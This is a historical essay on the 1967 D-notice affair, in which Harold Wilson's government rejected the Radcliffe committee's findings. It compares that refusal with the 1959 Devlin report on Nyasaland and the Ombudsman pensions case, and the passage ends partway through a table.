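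Emlyn Hooson, a Liberal MP, said the government's statement about its officials was itself inaccurate. Lohan, who interpreted the notices for the press, had told the inquiry that he disagreed with what Wilson said in February. Barber noted that ministers could not claim to know more than the committee, which had heard all about the operation and had also considered how the system worked.

The two sides also disagreed about who had adopted the narrow reading. The Attorney-General attributed it to the press and said ministers had discovered it only through this affair. Heath replied that the Radcliffe committee had not limited its finding to the press. He thought the whole D-notice committee, including its officials, had adopted the narrow reading, and that ministers and the Foreign Office had not known about it. Hooson thought the government must have acquiesced, since there was no record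 of it complaining. The report supports Heath, because the Radcliffe committee wrote only that a narrower interpretation "has prevailed in practice". If the officials on the D-notice committee had accepted that interpretation, the government could hardly say that the notices had "always" covered cables.

Wilson defended the government's reading by arguing that if the press's understanding decided what a notice meant, an editor could print a good story unless the secretary proved, with precise details, that the notice applied. To prove it, the secretary would have to reveal the operation that the notice was supposed to protect. Wilson said that no responsible government could accept this.

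This argument is serious, and the committee had seen the same difficulty, but it concerns what D-notices ought to say. The question was whether the *Express* had breached the existing ones. Viscount Dilhorne told the Lords that rejecting the committee's conclusion did nothing for security, and that the remedy was a new notice that clearly covered cables. The government had already agreed to have the 1956 notice rewritten, so editors would get a clearer rule whether or not Wilson had been right about the old one.

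### Whether it broke the procedure or conventions

The two documents were much closer on the third question. The committee found that the *Express* had not broken the procedure or conventions and that its editor, Derek Marks, had not decided to defy them. Marks had relied on Pincher's report that no D-notice applied.

In paragraph 26 of the White Paper, the government accepted that Marks had published "with no deliberate intention of evading or defying" the procedure. According to his evidence, he had not learned of the official view in time. The government regretted this and blamed "a failure on both sides to operate it properly" rather than a defect in the system.

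Wilson went a little further in the debate on 22 June. He said that in February, on the information he then had, he felt justified in telling the House that the newspaper knew a notice applied. After reading the evidence, he accepted the committee's view that the *Express* had not fully known this, "or at any rate" that its editor had not. After the telephone call to the Garrick Club on the night of publication, Sir Max Aitken had asked Marks about a D-notice, and Marks had not connected the question with the cable story. The committee had found this hard to believe, but it helped persuade Wilson that Marks really had not grasped the official view.

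This was a real concession, because in February Wilson had said that the newspaper "was repeatedly warned". But he did not apologise, and he blamed Lohan for not alerting his superiors in time and Pincher for breaking his promise to report back. He also left open what Pincher himself had understood.

Ministers also wrote in the White Paper that newspapers should in future normally accept the official interpretation of a notice. Barber thought this an odd criticism of the *Express*, which had asked the secretary for an interpretation and acted on what it believed he had said. Radcliffe rejected the principle itself. He said the notices belonged to a joint committee, and he saw no reason for an editor to give way to officials whenever there was doubt.

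### What the government accepted

The government welcomed the finding that interception practice had not changed. The Attorney-General said it answered the main attack in the article, and Wilson had already cited it several times on the day of publication. The finding supported what Wilson had told the Commons in February about the practice, which was more than forty years old. But the same passage confirmed that the practice existed and was regular, although a government press office had told Pincher the story was "ludicrous".

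Ministers also accepted nearly all the proposals for reform. By Gardiner's count, the committee had listed sixteen conclusions and recommendations, and the government accepted twelve of them without reservation. The changes included:

- a clearer definition of the secretary's functions, and a deputy to share the work;
- proper information for the secretary about the facts behind any request for a D-notice;
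- seats on the D-notice committee for senior officials from the Home Office and the Foreign Office, in place of two from the Ministry of Defence;
- a new text for the 1956 notice.

The government added its own requirement that future secretaries pass positive vetting, a background check for people who handle highly secret material. Gardiner explained that a vetted secretary could tell an editor from personal knowledge that a story would do harm, rather than only passing on the opinion of officials who knew.

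The government could accept all of this without difficulty. The committee thought there was "not much in the way of alteration" to recommend, and Chalfont told the Lords that the committee's proposals covered much the same ground as a paper the government had submitted to it. Officials had begun redrafting all the D-notices before the affair started.

The only disagreement about reform was brief. Ministers at first wanted some form of appeal or arbitration when officials and an editor could not agree. The committee had considered keeping a judge or privy counsellor on call but rejected the idea as unworkable, partly because that person would have to be available at any hour. By 22 June Wilson agreed that it was probably the wrong answer. Radcliffe remarked that the government had been wiser than his committee "for a very short time" on this point.

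### How far the two documents differed

Neither the Attorney-General nor Barber described the differences between the report and the White Paper very accurately. The Attorney-General said they were "more apparent than real", and Barber then told the Commons that Wilson had "quite simply rejected all three main findings".

Barber was right about the D-notices. He was also right that the government had rejected the finding on accuracy, although it did so largely by objecting to the article's tone, which the committee had not set out to judge. He was wrong about the third finding. In his speech he quoted the White Paper on the first two issues but dealt with the third in a single sentence, without quoting paragraph 26, which would not have supported him.

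The Attorney-General relied on the committee's remark that the words of the 1956 notice seemed to fit the story. He told the House that the committee did not really dissent from the government's view of that notice. Barber had interrupted to ask him to read out paragraph 60, and he did so, to laughter. His argument left out the committee's reason for its decision, that practice mattered more than wording. It also did not work for the 1961 notice, which Wilson had accused the *Express* of breaching along with the 1956 one, because the committee doubted that even the words of the 1961 notice applied.

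Wilson's own statements are the best evidence against the Attorney-General's claim that the government's difference with the committee was only apparent. On 13 June Wilson said the government disagreed with the committee "in this important finding" because, if the situation stayed as the report had left it, "it would be impossible to operate a satisfactory security system". Gardiner's figure of twelve out of sixteen is also a poor measure, because it gives a deputy for the secretary the same weight as the question of whether the prime minister had wrongly accused a newspaper.

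Heath said the government agreed with the report except where the committee had condemned Wilson's attack on the *Express*. This is close to the truth, but Wilson had also given up part of that attack when he accepted that the editor did not know officials thought a notice applied.

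## The Commons debate and what the refusal cost

### The two texts and the vote

On 22 June 1967, nine days after the Radcliffe report and the White Paper came out, the Commons had to choose between them. Under the government's motion, MPs would approve the White Paper but only "note" the report and its evidence, which in parliamentary language means acknowledging them without agreeing with them. They would also welcome the government's acceptance of all the recommendations on the D-notice system and endorse Wilson's plan to hold talks with the press. The Conservative amendment replaced all this with a single statement that the House "accepts" the report.

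The government had worded its motion so that an MP could vote for it out of support for the reforms, which hardly anyone opposed, without taking a position on whether the *Express* had breached a notice. Anyone who voted for the amendment was agreeing that Wilson's accusation had been wrong, though its text did not mention him.

Sir Harmar Nicholls, a Conservative, objected at the start that a minister whose conduct was at issue should speak first, so that others could examine his explanation. The Speaker answered that there were precedents both ways. The Attorney-General opened the debate and Wilson closed it, rising at 9.20 for a vote at ten. Barber told the House that Wilson would not risk letting a single MP speak after him. The order mattered because Wilson used his last minutes to say something damaging about Colonel Lohan that nobody could answer that night.

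Two of the three committee members took part in the debate. Selwyn Lloyd said that their conclusions were right and voted for the amendment. Shinwell thought the *Express* should not have published the article, but he had signed a report that cleared it, and he resented the White Paper as an implied rebuke. Ministers had thanked the committee, he said, so "why kick us downstairs?" He told MPs that he would have to go home, because he could not vote against his own report and would not vote with the Conservatives. Hansard does not list him on either side of the vote.

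Shinwell also thought there would have been no repercussions if ministers had published no White Paper and had simply asked the House to note the report. Wilson would have had to stop arguing with the committee, but he could have done so without saying that he agreed with it.

MPs first voted by 326 to 237 to keep the government's words in the motion, which defeated the amendment, and then carried the motion by 321 to 236. Labour had a large majority, and not all of its MPs who criticised the White Paper stayed away as Shinwell did. Charles Pannell had called the White Paper "a whitewash operation for the Foreign Office" and had said that Wilson should never have made his February statement, but he supported the motion. The few Liberals who voted sided with the Conservatives.

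The vote gave the White Paper the Commons' formal approval and protected Wilson from a parliamentary defeat. It could not settle what editors had understood the 1956 notice to mean, and how MPs voted is a poor guide to what they thought about that. Two weeks later, Radcliffe told the Lords that it was not much use rejecting a referee's decision, "even if you had a loyal vote to support you" (Hansard).

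### Whether the government was entitled to refuse

The Attorney-General argued that appointing a committee does not commit a government to agreeing with it. He quoted his Conservative predecessor, who had said the same in 1959, when the Macmillan government rejected findings of the Devlin report on Nyasaland. Heath had been a member of that government. Pannell cited Lloyd George, who had promised to adopt the report of the Sankey Commission, which examined the coal industry after the First World War, "in spirit as well as letter", and had then broken that promise.

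The Conservatives did not dispute that a government could reject the findings of a committee of inquiry. Barber agreed that this would sometimes happen, and thought that rejecting one of the three main findings might have been tolerable. Heath asked whether Wilson could reject them after telling the House in February that the government meant to rely on the committee's judgment. This was a better argument than claiming that no government may ever do so, because the Attorney-General's precedent did not refute it.

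Wilson replied that he could not honestly do what the opposition wanted. He and the Law Officers still believed that the notices applied, so telling the House otherwise would mean saying something "manifestly not true". The promise to rely on other people's judgment might reasonably have kept Wilson from repeating the charge, even though it could not make him share that judgment. Radcliffe said he would have felt no chagrin if Wilson had merely said that he still disagreed. He had never before spoken in a Lords debate on one of his own reports, but did so this time because the government had answered him with a White Paper.

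The Attorney-General also argued that the dispute was about opinion. He said the Devlin commission had dealt only with facts, and MPs in 1959 had not seen its evidence. The Radcliffe committee, he added, had interpreted the wording of two notices, and MPs could read nearly all the testimony. Barber answered that forming an opinion was much the same as forming a judgment, and Wilson had promised to rely on the committee's "judgment", not just its findings of fact. The committee's opinion also depended on a question of fact, which weakens the Attorney-General's distinction. The committee, which had questioned the witnesses, cleared the newspaper because editors and two successive secretaries had for years read the notice narrowly.

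Ministers had a stronger argument about responsibility. If an intelligence operation failed, Parliament would blame the government and not Lord Radcliffe. The Attorney-General said ministers could "transfer to no one" this responsibility, and Lord Chalfont told the Lords that it outweighed any consideration of popularity. Heath replied that the press had a majority on the committee that wrote the D-notices, so the government had never had the last word on what they meant. Ministers who wanted the last word would have to use the Official Secrets Act. Heath thought the whole trouble had come from Foreign Office officials who believed "that what they said went". If the story was so important, they could have called an emergency meeting of the committee or asked it for a new notice.

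Heath's account of the system was accurate, and it limits the argument from responsibility. Ministers had to decide what needed protection in future, but that did not make them the best judges of whether a newspaper had broken a past request that they had not written alone.

Wilson's main practical objection was that accepting the finding would leave the press to judge the danger to security. Shinwell partly agreed. He thought a responsible editor who was in any doubt and knew the government was worried would hold the story. Lloyd disagreed, saying that newspapers had to be convinced and that there would not be much political news if they always did what ministers and officials wanted.

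Wilson weakened this objection later in his speech. He praised the *Daily Mail* for holding the story after one appeal, "virtually unsupported by argument". He said every responsible editor in Fleet Street would have accepted an appeal made in that way, probably including the editor of the *Express*. But by the *Mail*'s account, Lohan had told the paper he was not relying on the two notices. If editors would hold a story because an official asked them seriously in the national interest, the narrow reading of the notices was less dangerous than Wilson claimed.

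The government's final argument was that the article had done damage. The committee had not seen the assessment of that damage, and Wilson said he was passing on in good faith what those in daily control of the activity had told him. He told MPs that he had not said the article had endangered lives, but that he could not say it had not, and "We shall never know." Some of them laughed. Chalfont argued in the Lords that losing a source of intelligence could do as much harm as letting in a spy.

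Lord Shawcross, a former Labour Attorney-General who was now a director of a newspaper company, thought the secret evidence was irrelevant. For him, the question was whether the article had told foreign agents anything new, and he expected them to know already that a government might read their cables. Viscount Dilhorne, who said he also had some knowledge of security, could not see how reporting a practice that dated from 1920 could endanger lives. Outsiders had no means of choosing between these views. The article may have caused harm by prompting someone to change how they communicated. That would show that the story mattered, but not that either notice had covered it.

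Heath's most serious complaint was that Wilson had set himself up as "the judge and jury in his own case". Radcliffe's committee had seen whatever it asked to see and had cross-examined everyone concerned. Wilson countered its findings with advice from the officials who had told him in February that the notices applied, and from Law Officers who belonged to his government. These advisers may have been right about the wording, and the editor and the defence correspondent of the *Daily Mail* agreed with them. But unlike the committee, the advisers were not independent of the accusation. The committee had also considered the *Mail*'s evidence and still found no breach.

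### Lohan's fall

Lohan lost the most. While ministers were preparing the White Paper, officials questioned him again about the events of February. The *Daily Telegraph* reported this on 9 June as an internal disciplinary matter. Wilson denied that it was a disciplinary inquiry and said that the government had failed to find the source of the leak (Hansard (1967)). Lohan maintained that he had gone through a disciplinary process. The *Spectator* complained that civil servants had questioned him without press members present and had apparently not kept the D-notice committee informed. The objection was fair, because he was supposed to serve both the government and the press.

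In the June debate Heath produced a letter, marked "Secret and Personal", in which the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence asked the editor of the *Express* about two small points. The first was whether Pincher and Lohan had spoken by telephone on Friday 17 February. The second was whether the newspaper had first sent for copies of the two notices on Monday the 20th, before it published, or on the Tuesday. Wilson explained that somebody had altered the date on a receipt. Heath thought the government should have sent any such conflict of evidence back to Radcliffe, and it is hard to see why it did not.

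Both the report and the White Paper mentioned that Lohan had not been through positive vetting. On 14 June he told the press that he had clearance at the highest level. During the debate, William Deedes, who was Lohan's MP, and Barber then challenged the government to address his clearance and a Labour member's allegations about him and Pincher. Wilson replied in the closing minutes that Lohan did not have full clearance, and that in 1964 officials had decided to make inquiries about him, partly because of "over-close association with journalists and especially with Mr. Chapman Pincher". Lohan was already resigning by then, so Wilson's remarks did not cause the resignation, though they changed how people would understand it. The Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, later confirmed that Lohan had given a month's notice, to expire at the end of July (Hansard's *Colonel Lohan*).

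Five days later MPs pressed Wilson on what he had said. He told them that the inquiries had not wholly removed the officials' anxiety, but that the officials had let Lohan stay in the post "for the time being" (Hansard, 1967). Nobody had completed Lohan's vetting because the post did not then require it. Wilson thought it should have, and accepted his share of the blame.

Heath said that in a letter of March 1966 very senior officials had recorded that they were all satisfied and saw no ground for questioning Lohan's reliability. Wilson did not deny that the letter existed, but said the correspondence also contained anxieties and offered to show Heath all the papers. Deedes pointed out that Lohan had been on probation in the first half of 1964, when the doubts first arose, and that the department had confirmed him in the job that June. Maurice Edelman, a Labour MP, asked what "over-close"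 could mean when associating with journalists was Lohan's job. Wilson declined to explain what he called "this philosophical expression".

MPs also wanted to know why nobody had told the Radcliffe committee about the 1964 inquiries. Wilson said that he and his ministers had not learned of them until some days after the report came out. But he also said that a week or two before the *Express* article he had been discussing whether the post needed vetting, and that officials had reopened Lohan's case that winter. Both statements could be true if ministers had discussed the post without seeing Lohan's file. However, somebody in the government had the file, and the government used Lohan as one of its chief witnesses before the committee.

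Radcliffe told the Lords that the committee had received no hint of doubt about Lohan. He did not think such doubt would have affected the inquiry unless someone had suggested an improper association between Lohan and Pincher. The committee would then have had to examine that separately, since it might have been relevant to their lunch. Wilson raised the matter only when the committee could no longer test it.

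Sir Arthur Vere Harvey, a Conservative MP, suggested to the Attorney-General that the Radcliffe inquiry be reopened (Hansard's *D Notices (Mr. Chapman Pincher)*). Jeremy Thorpe, the Liberal leader, made a similar proposal to Wilson, who replied that the committee had signed its report. Wilson instead offered Lohan a civil service procedure for answering any government statements that Lohan thought unfair. Sir Laurence Helsby, the head of the civil service, chaired the three-member board. The government promised to make the board's findings known but not to publish the evidence (Hansard (1967)).

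The board reported in August that the government's statements were "in accordance with the facts" and, in all the circumstances, "not unfair". Lohan accepted this. The Spectator's *The end of a shabby affair* (1967) called the report feeble and noted that it never mentioned Wilson by name. The magazine would have preferred to send the dispute to the new Parliamentary Commissioner, or ombudsman, who investigates complaints against departments. Its criticism was reasonable, because three civil servants had judged whether the prime minister had been fair to another civil servant, on evidence that nobody else could read.

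Wilson told the Commons about the suspicion of Lohan but left out the officials' conclusion of March 1966. What he said was probably accurate, but the omission hurt Lohan. Christopher Moran, a historian of official secrecy, has since gone further, and in a summary published by the University of Warwick he describes Wilson as smearing Lohan with "fabricated accusations". The records do not support the word "fabricated". Officials did make inquiries in 1964, and Heath, who had seen or heard of part of the correspondence, disputed how they had ended but not that they took place.

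### The press and the Lords

Most newspapers had disagreed with Wilson since February, and the White Paper gave them a second grievance. The *Daily Mirror*, which usually supported Labour, remarked that Wilson refused to let go once he had got his teeth into anything except his tongue. Cecil King, the head of the company that owned the *Mirror*, thought the coverage was the "worst press any Prime Minister has had in my day". King was not a neutral witness, since he publicly called for Wilson's removal the following year, but Chalfont, on the government's side, also told the Lords that criticism in the press had been almost universal.

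A few journalists also blamed their own profession. A columnist in The Spectator (1967) wrote on 23 June that ignorant comment in newspapers weakened those in Whitehall who wanted less secrecy. The columnist also thought Wilson's quarrel with Radcliffe was important because Radcliffe seemed to have moved over the years from Whitehall's view towards Fleet Street's. Radcliffe was a judge who had inquired into security before, and the government had trusted him with its secrets.

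The Lords debated the affair on 6 July. Dilhorne said his motion was not a censure motion, and speakers were freer than MPs had been to consider the merits. Lord Carrington, for the Conservatives, suggested that Wilson would have done better to accept the report and keep quiet. Chalfont answered that this would have been easy, but that no government "of courage and integrity" would have done it. Shawcross regretted that the government had not apologised to the three men at the *Express* whose patriotism he thought it had questioned. Dilhorne asked for a promise that ministers would publish the findings on Lohan if he wished, and would not repudiate them as they had repudiated Radcliffe's. The second request was presumably sarcastic, but the government's rejection of Radcliffe's report did give people less reason to trust the next inquiry.

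### What changed in the D-notice system

Wilson had begun talks with editors before the June debate. Nearly all of them opposed major changes to the D-notice committee, including the idea of choosing its chairman and secretary from the newspaper world. By January 1968 ministers had carried out the Radcliffe committee's main proposals. Lohan's successor, Sir Norman Denning, was an admiral who had been a senior figure in naval intelligence.

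In October 1967 the *Express* tested the new arrangements. It printed the names of the heads of MI5 and MI6, which were about to appear in an American magazine, and argued that no convention could apply to something already published abroad. Denning told newspapers that the system had never been used to stop them repeating such facts from foreign journals. As in February, the two sides disagreed about the limits of the system, but this time the secretary's answer did not lead to a public accusation from the prime minister.

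In 1971 the committee replaced its accumulated notices with standing ones, each giving general guidance on a subject. Notice No. 10, on the British intelligence services, was still in force in 1976, when the journalist Tony Bunyan was finishing a book on political policing that dealt with much of the same material. In *My brush with the D-Notice Committee*, he remembered the committee as a shadowy body whose secretary expected the press to consult him even about stories already published overseas. If that is right, Denning's relaxed answer of 1967 no longer applied.

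The affair may have hastened the standing notices, but there is little evidence that it caused them. Officials had started redrafting all the notices before Lawson visited a newspaper office, and four years passed before the new set appeared. The changes to the secretary's post and the D-notice committee's membership are easier to connect with 1967, because the Radcliffe committee recommended them and the government accepted the recommendations and said it was acting on them. The government's rejection of the main findings did not change the rules.

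Its effect on trust is much harder to establish. A useful baseline comes from a group that Shawcross had chaired two years earlier for Justice, a law reform organisation. The group heard from journalists and officials when there was no quarrel, and found "mutual confidence" between the press and the secretary, then Lohan. Dilhorne feared in July 1967 that the system would never work so well again. Donald McLachlan, the former editor of the *Sunday Telegraph*, later wrote that the world of the D-notices could "never be the same". Both were predictions or impressions, and nobody seems to have repeated the Justice group's inquiry to check them.

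Radcliffe doubted that complete trust was desirable. He told the Lords that the press ought to be suspicious of what governments said, and that ministers could not order people to have confidence by issuing a White Paper. They had to earn it by acts that matched their words. On that view, the damage came from the gap between what Wilson had promised in February and what he did in June, and new procedures would not repair it.

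Editors nevertheless kept their places on the committee and went on negotiating over its notices. *National security, secrecy and the media* (2011) describes British newspapers and broadcasters voluntarily censoring themselves on official advice during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Individual editors may have believed ministers less after 1967, but enough of them kept cooperating for the system to survive.

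### How Wilson and historians judged it

Wilson came to regret the affair. Moran quotes him as calling his own behaviour "gratuitous" and one of the "costliest mistakes" of nearly six years in office. Marcia Williams, his political secretary, remembered that Downing Street became obsessed with the matter and that it drained his energy and morale over many months. Neither had any reason to exaggerate the harm, so their accounts are good evidence that the affair hurt him. They are less helpful for judging how much harm the refusal alone did, because by June Wilson had already accused a newspaper on weak grounds and resisted an inquiry before giving way. Moran counts the attack on the *Express* as Wilson's first error and the rejection of the privy counsellors' verdict as his second.

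Moran thinks the affair has a genuine claim to be the British Watergate, and told The Spectator's *Secrecy and the state in modern Britain* that it was a watershed in British journalism. The comparison is too strong if it refers to the outcome. Richard Nixon lost the presidency, whereas Wilson won the vote, stayed in office until the 1970 election and became prime minister again in 1974. No minister resigned over the cables. The comparison makes more sense as a comment on how angry the press became and how much Wilson's response escalated a small incident.

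The official history of the D-notice system supports the view that 1967 mattered a great deal to the people who ran it. Nicholas Wilkinson, who wrote the history and was secretary of the committee from 1999 to 2004, gave the affair its own 60-page part, slightly more than he gave the First World War and twice as much as he gave the Second.

A reviewer in Lobster, a magazine about intelligence and politics, thought Moran's version too kind to the journalists. The reviewer felt that Moran underplayed how far hatred of the Labour government had motivated Pincher and Lohan, and gave too little attention to the American National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and which the reviewer considered the real subject of the story. Wilson had also suspected a political motive, and told the Commons that the *Express* would not have printed the article under a Conservative government. He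 may have been right, but the committee's finding did not depend on the newspaper's motive, because a newspaper that wants to embarrass a government can still follow the D-notices, and the *Express* had asked the secretary whether one applied.

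## Other British refusals: Nyasaland in 1959 and the ombudsman cases

### The alleged massacre plot

When Sir Elwyn Jones, the Attorney-General, defended the White Paper in June 1967, he relied on an example from 1959 in Nyasaland, a British protectorate in central Africa that is now Malawi. In 1953 Britain had joined Nyasaland to Northern and Southern Rhodesia in a federation. Most Africans there opposed it because they expected the white minority of Southern Rhodesia to dominate. The Nyasaland African Congress, led by Dr Hastings Banda, campaigned to leave.

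On 3 March 1959, after about two weeks of riots, the Governor, Sir Robert Armitage, declared a state of emergency. Police and troops arrested Banda and other Congress leaders that morning, and the authorities eventually held about 1,300 people without trial. The Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the Commons the same day that Congress had planned to murder Europeans, Asians and moderate Africans, and that "a massacre was being planned". His junior minister, Julian Amery, spoke of a conspiracy to murder and reminded MPs of the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya. Like Wilson in 1967, both ministers made a specific accusation in Parliament before anyone independent had examined the evidence.

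Labour MPs doubted the accusation, and some suspected that the Federation's prime minister had pushed Armitage into the arrests. The government appointed a commission under Mr Justice Devlin, a High Court judge. According to Hansard (1959), its task was to investigate the disturbances and what had led to them. Devlin had supported the Conservatives and his three colleagues belonged to the party, so ministers could hardly blame the result on political hostility. The commission spent five weeks in Nyasaland, where it sat in private. In all it heard 455 witnesses individually and about 1,300 in groups.

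The commission agreed with the government on the largest question, finding that by 3 March the authorities "had either to act or to abdicate" and needed emergency powers. It also found that Congress leaders had met secretly on 25 January and decided on "an all-out campaign to defy the Government, violence not excluded". People at the meeting had talked a great deal about beating and killing Europeans.

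But the commission did not think this talk amounted to a plan for assassination or massacre. "We have rejected the evidence, such as it is, for the murder plot", it wrote. It accepted Banda's explanation of why he had missed the meeting, and thought he would have intervened if he had known anyone was even discussing murder. It found that the security forces had used illegal force in some arrests, burned houses and confiscated farm tools. It also called Nyasaland a police state, though "no doubt only temporarily".

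*The Devlin commission (1959)*, an article on the legal history of the episode, calls the report unique because no other commission led by a British judge considered in general how a colonial government had responded to a problem of law and order.

### A reply in the Governor's name

Lennox-Boyd told the Commons on 16 July that he had received the report that day and had invited the Governor back for weekend consultations (Hansard, 1959). He did not mention that the Colonial Office had already seen a draft. Devlin had agreed to this before signing, and he and his colleagues had softened some criticisms in response. Armitage meanwhile used the draft to prepare a rebuttal.

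That weekend Armitage joined a working party at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Amery and the Lord Chancellor were members, as was the Attorney-General, Sir Reginald Manningham-Buller. They and senior officials wrote a despatch, formally a letter from the Governor to the Colonial Secretary, answering the commission's criticisms. Lennox-Boyd published the despatch with the commission's report on 23 July.

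Amery drafted a passage arguing that the commission was wrong to distinguish between assassinating a few people and massacring many, since both were murder. Five days after publication, Manningham-Buller made the same argument in the Commons and attributed it to the Governor. Ministers were asking MPs to prefer the Governor's view to the commission's, and MPs could not know that ministers had helped to write the Governor's view.

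Some people objected to the despatch even without knowing this. In a Lords debate reported in Hansard, one peer called its publication alongside the report "highly improper" and, as far as the speaker knew, unprecedented. The peer thought it impertinent for a Governor to argue in print with the commission that had investigated his territory. In a *Spectator* article, *The Devlin Report*, Creighton (1959) praised the commission's work and thought the despatch had "an air of exculpation". In 1967 Wilson also published his answer on the same day as the report, but he openly presented it as the government's view.

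### The motion and the vote

The Commons debated the report on 28 July. Manningham-Buller moved that the House take note of the report and the despatch, and thank the commission. The motion also endorsed the commission's conclusions that Congress had adopted a policy of violence and that the emergency was fully justified, but left out its findings on the murder plot, the illegal force and the police state. James Callaghan, for Labour, moved an amendment stating simply that the House "accepts the Report".

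In 1967 Jones quoted Manningham-Buller's argument that appointing a commission did not bind a government to agree with it. Manningham-Buller had supported the argument by recalling a committee he once sat on under two eminent judges, most of whose conclusions the Labour government of the time had not implemented (Hansard, 1959). The comparison was weak because a government can only implement recommendations, and the Devlin commission had made none. Callaghan argued that ministers were rejecting the facts themselves, and read out the passage in which the commission said that its task was "to report and not to make recommendations" and that it had tried to provide "a firm basis of fact".

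The most important disagreement was about Banda, because he was still in detention. Manningham-Buller pointed out that, according to the commission's own report, Banda had appointed the three extremists who ran Congress, one of the meetings to plan the January conference had taken place in his house, and he had never categorically condemned violence. Manningham-Buller said the commission's conclusion about Banda was "against the weight of the evidence", and that its impression of him as a witness could not outweigh these facts.

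That argument was better than a bare statement of disagreement. But the commission had questioned Banda, and Callaghan noted that the Governor had not spoken to him since. Callaghan also produced a private letter that Banda had sent him on 9 January. In it Banda gave the least he would accept in the coming constitutional talks, which was less than Congress was demanding in public, and wrote, "I am against violence, whatever the papers may say." The letter could not prove what Banda knew about a meeting held two weeks later, but it fitted the commission's view of him better than the government's.

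Manningham-Buller was less convincing when he defended what ministers had said in March. He told MPs that neither Lennox-Boyd nor Amery had ever used the word "plot", although he admitted that Amery had described the January meeting as a conspiracy to murder. His stronger point was that seven sources, none of whom knew of the others, had reported talk of bloodshed. A Governor could reasonably take precautions on that basis, even if the reports later proved wrong. Callaghan replied that Armitage had not mentioned a murder plot when he announced the emergency by radio, and that nobody in Nyasaland was recorded using the phrase until 7 March, after ministers had spoken in London.

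Ministers accepted some of the criticism. Lennox-Boyd said that he and the Nyasaland government deeply regretted the gagging of prisoners, which had come to light mainly through the commission's inquiries. He could not punish anyone for it, because the authorities had promised, at Devlin's request, not to prosecute on the basis of what the inquiry uncovered. He also regretted the burning of houses but denied that anyone in authority had approved illegal force.

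The government defeated Callaghan's amendment by 317 votes to 254 and carried its motion by 316 to 254. The Spectator (1959) wrote in October that a government that accepted the favourable findings and contradicted the others had lost "all sense of responsibility and of shame".

Callaghan had asked whether Africans could trust future commissions if ministers kept only the findings they liked. Within months the government's policy began to change. Iain Macleod replaced Lennox-Boyd that autumn and asked Devlin for advice. Macleod released Banda on 1 April 1960 and began negotiating with him, which would have been much harder if the commission had found that Banda was planning murder. The emergency ended in June, and Nyasaland became independent in 1964. The report still had some use after the Commons vote, but Banda spent another eight months in detention after that vote.

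### Whether Nyasaland helps Wilson's case

Jones told the Commons in 1967 that Callaghan's 1959 amendment had been in the same terms as the one the Conservatives were now proposing, and suggested that they had copied it. He also said that no Conservative had voted against the 1959 motion or abstained. The 1959 division lists must have been awkward for both front benches. Heath had counted the government's votes as a teller, and Barber had voted to reject the amendment. Wilson, Shinwell and Jones himself had voted to accept Devlin's report.

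Jones could therefore use the example to embarrass Heath, but not easily to justify Wilson. He quoted the principle Manningham-Buller had stated and then condemned how the Macmillan government had used it. Hansard records him remarking, correctly, that it would be surprising if ministers had "no hand" in the Governor's despatch. He then had to explain why the 1967 refusal was more respectable, and he relied on the distinctions between fact and interpretation and between unpublished and published evidence.

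The first distinction has some merit in principle. People who have questioned the witnesses can usually judge what happened better than a minister who has not, but they have less of an advantage in judging what a piece of wording means. The Radcliffe committee, however, had not decided the case on the wording alone.

Jones also overstated how factual the Nyasaland dispute was. The commission and the government agreed that people had talked about killing Europeans but disagreed about whether this talk amounted to a plan, a distinction that Manningham-Buller called "too subtle for me". Whether Nyasaland was a police state also depended partly on how one described agreed facts. Both governments rejected judgments that depended on evidence, and the difference between them was one of degree.

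The published evidence helps Jones more. In 1959 nobody outside the inquiry could compare Banda's testimony with the government's doubts about it. Publication made the 1967 refusal more open, but also made its weakness easier to see.

Neither distinction deals with Wilson's promise to rely on the committee's judgment. Callaghan said that Lennox-Boyd had invited the opposition to give the Devlin commission its full confidence. Asking others to trust an inquiry is close to promising to follow it, but not quite the same, so Wilson was in a worse position on this point than Macmillan's ministers.

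Manningham-Buller, by then Viscount Dilhorne, led the criticism of Wilson's refusal in the Lords in July 1967. The old motion he mentioned was his own on Nyasaland, which was a better precedent for Wilson than he wanted to admit. His case against Banda did come largely from the commission's report, as he said, but he had used its facts to reach the opposite conclusion. He had also relied on the informers' reports, which the commission thought the least valuable evidence it had.

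### The Ombudsman and the lost pensions

In 1959 and 1967 the only formal test of the government's refusal was a vote in the House of Commons, where it had a majority. The courts have since added another test for cases where the government rejects a report by the Parliamentary Ombudsman. Wilson's government created this post, formally the Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration, in the year of the D-notice affair. The ombudsman takes up complaints that MPs pass on from the public. A later ombudsman explained in a report that the office was meant to guarantee "an independent and authoritative voice for aggrieved citizens".

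The Ombudsman looks for maladministration, meaning faults such as delay, neglect, bias or incompetence in how a department acted. Maladministration does not cover the merits of a decision. If the Ombudsman finds that it has caused injustice, the report may recommend a remedy, such as compensation. Everyone in the later litigation agreed that ministers did not have to follow the recommendations, but they disagreed about whether ministers had to accept the findings.

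The dispute began with company pensions. Under a final salary scheme, an employer promises a pension based on the worker's salary at the end of their employment. If the scheme closes without enough money, members who have not yet retired can lose much of their pension. The Pensions Action Group, which campaigned for these members, estimated that at least 125,000 people lost company pensions between 1997 and 2005.

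On 15 March 2006 the Ombudsman published *Trusting in the pensions promise*, a report on the government's part in these losses. According to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the Ombudsman found that official leaflets issued between 1996 and 2004 were misleading and incomplete. The leaflets encouraged people to stay in company schemes without warning that they could lose their pensions if the scheme wound up.

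The case centred on a 1996 leaflet known as PEC 3. It explained a new law that Parliament had passed after Robert Maxwell, the newspaper owner, took money from his companies' pension funds. The leaflet said the government "wanted to remove any worries people had" about the safety of their company pensions. The new funding rules gave members only a reasonable expectation, not a guarantee, of getting the equivalent of what they were owed.

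The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions rejected the finding of maladministration on 16 March, the day after publication, according to the New Law Journal. The department argued that PEC 3 was brief, general and introductory, and that readers could reasonably be expected to find out more about their own schemes before relying on it. Several people who had lost pensions, including a Mr Bradley, asked the High Court to review the minister's decision.

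### What counts as a cogent reason

The High Court gave judgment in February 2007. As *Bradley and Others, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* summarises it, the judge held that the Ombudsman's findings of fact bound ministers unless someone could show objectively that they were flawed or irrational. The government appealed, and on 7 February 2008 the Court of Appeal adopted a less strict rule, with Sir John Chadwick giving the main reasoning. The competing views were these:

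| Who held the view | When a minister may reject a finding |
|---|---|
| The Ombudsman | Only after a court has quashed the finding |
| The High Court, 2007 | Only if the finding of fact is objectively flawed or irrational |
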